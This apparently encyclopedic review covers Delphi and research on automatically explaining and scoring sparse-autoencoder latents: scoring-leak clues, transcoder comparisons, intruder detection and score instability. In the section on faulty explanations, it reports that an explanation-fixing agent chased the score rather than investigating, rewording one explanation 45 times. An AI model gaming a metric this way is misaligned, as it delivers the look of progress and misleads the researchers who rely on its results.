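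The clues in the marks cannot affect detection, because its passages have no marks, but the repeated examples can. In fuzzing, a scorer that relied on the marks alone would do well with any explanation. Llama scored only 0.51 in the baseline with borrowed, wrong explanations, which suggests that it did not rely on the marks alone. However, that result comes from the paper's older code, which Chen did not test, so the marks in those passages may have been less revealing.

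Chen found similar clues in the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, which uses a fork of Delphi's predecessor. For 500 random GPT-2 latents, 91.3% of the positives had their strongest activation on the middle token of a 17-token window. A rule that accepted a passage when its middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that had judged the same passages scored 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code and a presumed seed. If the negatives' marks were in random positions instead, the rule would average 0.880 and beat the models on only 523 of 1,001 runs.

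According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, negatives have the same proportion of marked tokens as positives, but Chen calculated an average of 3.6 marks per negative and 1.9 per positive. The code uses a count of every active token to set the number of marks in a negative, but marks only the more strongly active tokens in a positive. A rule based on the difference in marks reached 0.969.

There is little sign that the language models used the middle-token clue. Each of three scorers still accepted at least 9 of the 11 positives whose middle token had no mark. Chen could not tell whether the models used the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on latents where the counting rule also did well.

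A scorer trained on such passages is more vulnerable. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens would activate a feature. A version that never received an explanation scored 83% as high as the full model. The full model's score fell by 63% on ordinary text cut at random points.

The clues might inflate scores without changing the order of the latents. Chen tested this on 49 latents, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the randomly cut text, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The test did not show, by a criterion fixed in advance, that the clues had reordered the latents. It covered one scorer and one SAE, and did not involve fuzzing. The criterion could also have missed a moderate distortion, because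 in a check with artificial data it detected a problem only when the clue contributed about 60% or more of the score.

Chen proposes giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive for the same latent. The marks would then have the same distribution in both groups, and no rule based on them alone could be expected to beat 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build the new test, and EleutherAI appears not to have replied publicly or released a fix as of early December 2026. Users can run shuffled explanations through the same fuzzing passages, and Delphi already has a loader for random explanations. If the shuffled explanations score well above 0.5, the scorer is using something other than the explanation.

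## What research with Delphi has found

In the Delphi paper, Paulo and colleagues used the library to test whether SAE latents are easier to explain than neurons. On Gemma 2 9b, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for an SAE with about 131,000 latents per layer and 0.73 for one with 16,000. Neurons scored only 0.62, even when the team counted just the 32 most active on each token. The gap was wider on Llama 3.1 8b, where latents scored 0.81 and neurons 0.55. That neuron score was no better than the Gemma baseline with random SAE weights.

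### Transcoders against SAEs

In January 2025 Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders. They trained both kinds of network on the feedforward layers of small models and ran Delphi with the same settings each time. Llama 3.1 70B explained each latent from 40 passages and was tested on 50 activating and 50 non-activating ones. The team scored about 500 latents per network on fuzzing and detection, and 50 on simulation. They also measured how much the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, rose when the network's output replaced the layer's own. With 32 active latents per token, the results were:

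| Model | Network | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | SAE | 0.746 | 0.702 | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| | Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.787 | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| | Skip transcoder | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | SAE | 0.784 | 0.727 | 0.35 | 0.49% |
| | Skip transcoder | 0.895 | 0.838 | 0.51 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.34 | 1.50% |
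| | Skip transcoder | 0.857 | 0.794 | 0.44 | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| | Skip transcoder | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.44 | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, most of the gain in scores came from switching to a transcoder. The skip connection added little to the scores, but it fixed a weakness of the plain transcoder, which disturbed the model more than the SAE did. The transcoders' explanations also worked better on weakly activating passages and produced fewer false positives. The lead in fuzzing scores shrank from 0.118 on Pythia 160M to 0.041 on Gemma, but the two comparisons also differ in number of latents and training text, so model size may not be the reason.

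The team concluded that interpretability researchers "should shift their focus" from SAEs trained on feedforward outputs to skip transcoders. They gave the same advice to anyone planning to train several SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Training SAEs on neighbouring layers wastes computing power because the SAEs learn very similar latents.

The table supports the first recommendation better than the second, because it includes no residual-stream SAEs. In the Delphi paper, residual-stream SAEs scored slightly higher than feedforward SAEs (0.81 against 0.79 for fuzzing on Llama 3.1 8b). That difference is much smaller than most of the transcoders' leads, so the second recommendation may well be right too. Transcoders had no clear advantage on two tests that do not use explanations. One measured how well the latents support simple classifiers.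 The other tested for feature absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for the token "lion", keeps a more general latent, such as one for "starts with L", from firing.

### Replacing a layer with its explanations

If explanations fully capture what latents do, a model should still work when predictions based on the explanations replace the real activations. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using a skip transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M.

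They gave Llama 3 8B a latent's explanation and a passage, and asked it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on the last token, from zero to ten. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. Doing this for all 32,768 latents produced a full set of predicted activations, which the transcoder's decoder turned into an output for the layer. Ten thousand passages required about 327 million predictions.

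Llama predicted high activations far too often, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled its predictions separately for each latent:

$$\hat a = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is Llama's prediction, $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the cumulative distribution of its predictions for that latent, and $F_{\text{true}}$ is that of the real activations. A prediction at the 99th percentile of Llama's predictions becomes the value at the 99th percentile of the real activations. Since most latents are inactive on nearly every token, this mapping sets most predictions to zero.

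Even with this correction, the rewritten model performed like a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of its data. Setting the layer's output to zero hurt performance about as much. Using the transcoder with its real activations had already reduced the model to the level of a version trained on 25% of the data, and using the explanations reduced it further. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. The rewritten model did beat zeroing when the rescaling used the empirical distribution of activations as its target. Paulo and Belrose expected a larger calibration sample to help in the same way, but it would have cost too much to test.

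They attribute the failure mainly to false positives. With $N$ latents, of which $k$ are active, a predictor with specificity $s_p$ (the share of inactive latents it correctly calls inactive) will on average produce

$$(1-s_p)(N-k)$$

false positives. At 99% specificity that is $0.01 \times 32{,}736 \approx 327$ latents wrongly predicted to fire, when only 32 really do. The measured specificity was about 80%, which implies roughly 6,500. Keeping the false positives down to 32 would take a specificity of 99.9%.

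Detection scores do not reveal the problem because half of the test passages activate the latent. If an explanation lets the scorer accept 90% of the activating passages and reject 80% of the others, it scores 0.85. Explanations this accurate would produce mostly false alarms if they were used to predict every latent at every token. Detection scores were still useful for comparing explanations, since those with higher scores had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity in this experiment.

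Paulo and Belrose concluded that explanations need more detail about when a latent does not fire, and suggested writing them from pairs of very similar latents. But some of the errors may have come from the predictor, Llama 3 8B, which is a small model. The experiment does not show how well a stronger model would have done with the same explanations.

### Measuring interpretability without explanations

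By July 2025 Paulo and Belrose had come to doubt that explanations were the right way to judge an SAE. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, they object that scores depend on how the explanation was written, and they reject the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits in a few words. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. They treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept language models as judges only to the extent that the models agree with people.

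Their main alternative is intruder detection. The judge reads five passages and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the passages activate the latent at a similar strength, while the intruder activates only other latents. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The intruder has as many marked tokens as the others have on average, rounded down, so counting them does little to help the judge.

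Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and found the intruder 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Several automatic measures agreed well with their results:

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
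|---|---|
| Intruder detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder detection, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 |
| Intruder detection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Part of the advantage over fuzzing and detection is to be expected, because the models and the humans did the same task in intruder detection. The human judges had also invented the test. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human judges' results correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's.

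Example embedding, the other new method, checks whether a latent's activating passages have similar embeddings. It needs only a model with 22 million parameters and is very fast, but such a model's embeddings depend little on which token is marked. Delphi now includes both methods. They suit comparisons between whole networks, but someone who wants to know what a particular latent responds to still needs an explanation.

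Paulo and Belrose also used the intruder task to study whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. In this version, all five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different tenth of its activation range. If latents were simple on-off signals with one meaning each, the odd one out could be found only by guessing. Llama 70B found it up to 51% of the time when the other four were from the top tenth, so many latents do not fit that description.

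### Faulty explanations and low-scoring experts

The explanations that Paulo and colleagues released with Neuronpedia cover three sets of SAEs for Gemma 2 9b and two for Llama 3.1 8b. Other researchers have run the code themselves, including Parkhamchuk and Payne, who examined Delphi's explanations in a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI alignment research programme.

They read the explanations of the first 50 latents in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, all written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They judged 19 of them faulty:

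- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input of what appeared to be output latents.
- Three were unclear or too long, including one of 89 words for a pattern that the two researchers described in 14.
- Two were wrong, such as "short substrings" for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u".

The test was strict because an explanation failed if it missed any one of five criteria. The standard pipeline does not look for output latents, so those seven failures are due more to the method's design than to careless explanations. The 38% failure rate comes from only 50 latents in one layer, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

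Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write its own test sentences, change a latent's activation to see the effect on the output, and revise its explanation. They also asked human interpretability researchers to explain latents with Neuronpedia's tools. On the 27 latents that all three methods covered, the average scores were:

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
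|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.875 | 0.838 |
| Agent | 0.809 | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.816 |
| Human experts | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.676 |

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, or at least $6,000 for an SAE of this size, and did not improve the scores. It often tried to raise the scores instead of investigating. On one latent, it reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of two percentage points. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did report gains with their agent, so the failure may be specific to the first agent's design.

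The experts' low scores are harder to explain. Nearly all of the gap is in detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the explanation. On embedding, which involves no such judgement, the experts scored almost as high. For one latent, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 0.975 on detection, while the human explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 0.59. The scorer must have misapplied the human explanation, because a correct reading would accept every passage that the shorter one accepts, and the two extra phrases are too rare in random text to cause such a drop.

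For another latent, the expert wrote that it "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 0.55 on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 0.855. The scorer may not have made a mistake here, because detection does not test claims about output. In both cases, the explanation that Parkhamchuk and Payne considered better got the lower score, but they did not show this for all 27 latents. They also read the results as weak evidence that many latents have no clean one-sentence explanation, which would limit the score of any method.

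In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, human explanations had scored about as well as machine-written ones on detection and fuzzing. The two results are compatible if an explanation's style affects its score more than who wrote it. The SPAR experts' criteria included edge cases and downstream effects, and the added qualifications seem to have made the scorer less accurate. The studies also used different models, SAEs and scorers, so style is only the most likely reason. Either way, the low scores are poor evidence that the experts' understanding of the latents was less accurate than Delphi's explanations.

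### How much the pipeline affects the scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, tests whether a latent's score stays the same when incidental details of the method change. The team wrote their own version of Delphi's tests instead of running Delphi itself. They varied the text corpus, the random sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effects with those of switching between three SAE designs. The models were Pythia 160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model.

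The pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than SAE design did, on every test and for both models. The shares differ between the paper's text and its tables. SAE design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where its share is 11% in the text and 15% in the table. The corpus alone accounts for 50% in the text and 46% in the table.

To measure how stable individual scores were, the team used the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

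$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 counts as poor. On Pythia, detection scores had an ICC of 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across random draws, while fuzzing scores had ICCs of 0.08 and 0.35. For one latent, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from -0.18 to 0.73. Some variation between corpora is legitimate, since a latent may behave differently in computer code and in Wikipedia articles, but the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

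Delphi's own scores are probably steadier. The team gave its explainer only the ten strongest passages and tested detection on ten activating and ten non-activating ones, all from a corpus of 320,000 tokens. The transcoder study used five times as many test passages per latent, which on its own would cut the random error in each score by a factor of about 2.2. It also used ten million tokens and sampled from the whole activation range.

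The objection does little to weaken the transcoder result on Pythia 160M. The team tested no transcoders, and their average scores were much more stable than those of individual latents. Within each experiment, average detection and fuzzing scores on that model changed by less than 0.04 across corpora and draws. The transcoder study averaged about 500 latents, put both networks through the same pipeline, and found gaps of 0.107 and 0.118. The gaps on Gemma, at about 0.04, are closer to the size of the corpus effect, so that comparison would be worth repeating on other text. Simulation averages were far less stable, ranging from -0.12 to 0.52 across draws, and the transcoder study simulated only 50 latents per network, so its simulation results are the weakest part of the case for transcoders.

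The findings matter more for anyone who selects the highest-scoring latents for study or compares scores from papers with different set-ups. For detection and simulation, the top ten latents from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as expected by chance.

### High scores from models that have learned nothing

Even a stable score might not show that an SAE has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. They built their evaluation on Delphi's code and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score explanations for 100 latents per SAE.

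In many settings, the fuzzing scores for trained and random models were similar. They overlapped on the largest model and differed more clearly on the smallest. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that repeated tokens no longer shared an embedding. Scores then fell to about chance.

This result is compatible with the Delphi paper, where an SAE with random weights scored only 0.55 on fuzzing, because the two experiments left different parts untrained. The Delphi paper's baseline used an untrained SAE on a trained language model, while Heap and colleagues used trained SAEs on untrained language models. Together, the results show that the scores depend on training the SAE but can be high even when the language model has learned nothing.

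A random network can still produce explainable latents because it treats each token consistently. If "Stark" always enters as the same list of numbers, its trace survives the random layers, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. Such a latent is easy to describe and easy to score. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

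Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, so a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. In random models, entropy tended to be low, and latents with higher entropy had worse scores. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and high scores, so they fired on many different tokens with a common meaning. An average fuzzing score does not separate the two kinds of latent.

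Heap and colleagues recommend running the same evaluation on a randomised model for comparison. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest, and their evidence comes only from the Pythia family. Parkhamchuk and Payne's results on Gemma are consistent with theirs. Delphi's average score was 0.895 on the five latents whose activation was most concentrated on one token, and 0.762 on the five whose activation was most spread out.

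The same effect could explain part of the transcoders' lead over SAEs. If transcoder latents fire on fewer distinct tokens than SAE latents, they would score higher without capturing more of what the model has learned. Comparing the entropy of the two kinds of latent would test this, as would repeating the transcoder study on a randomised model.
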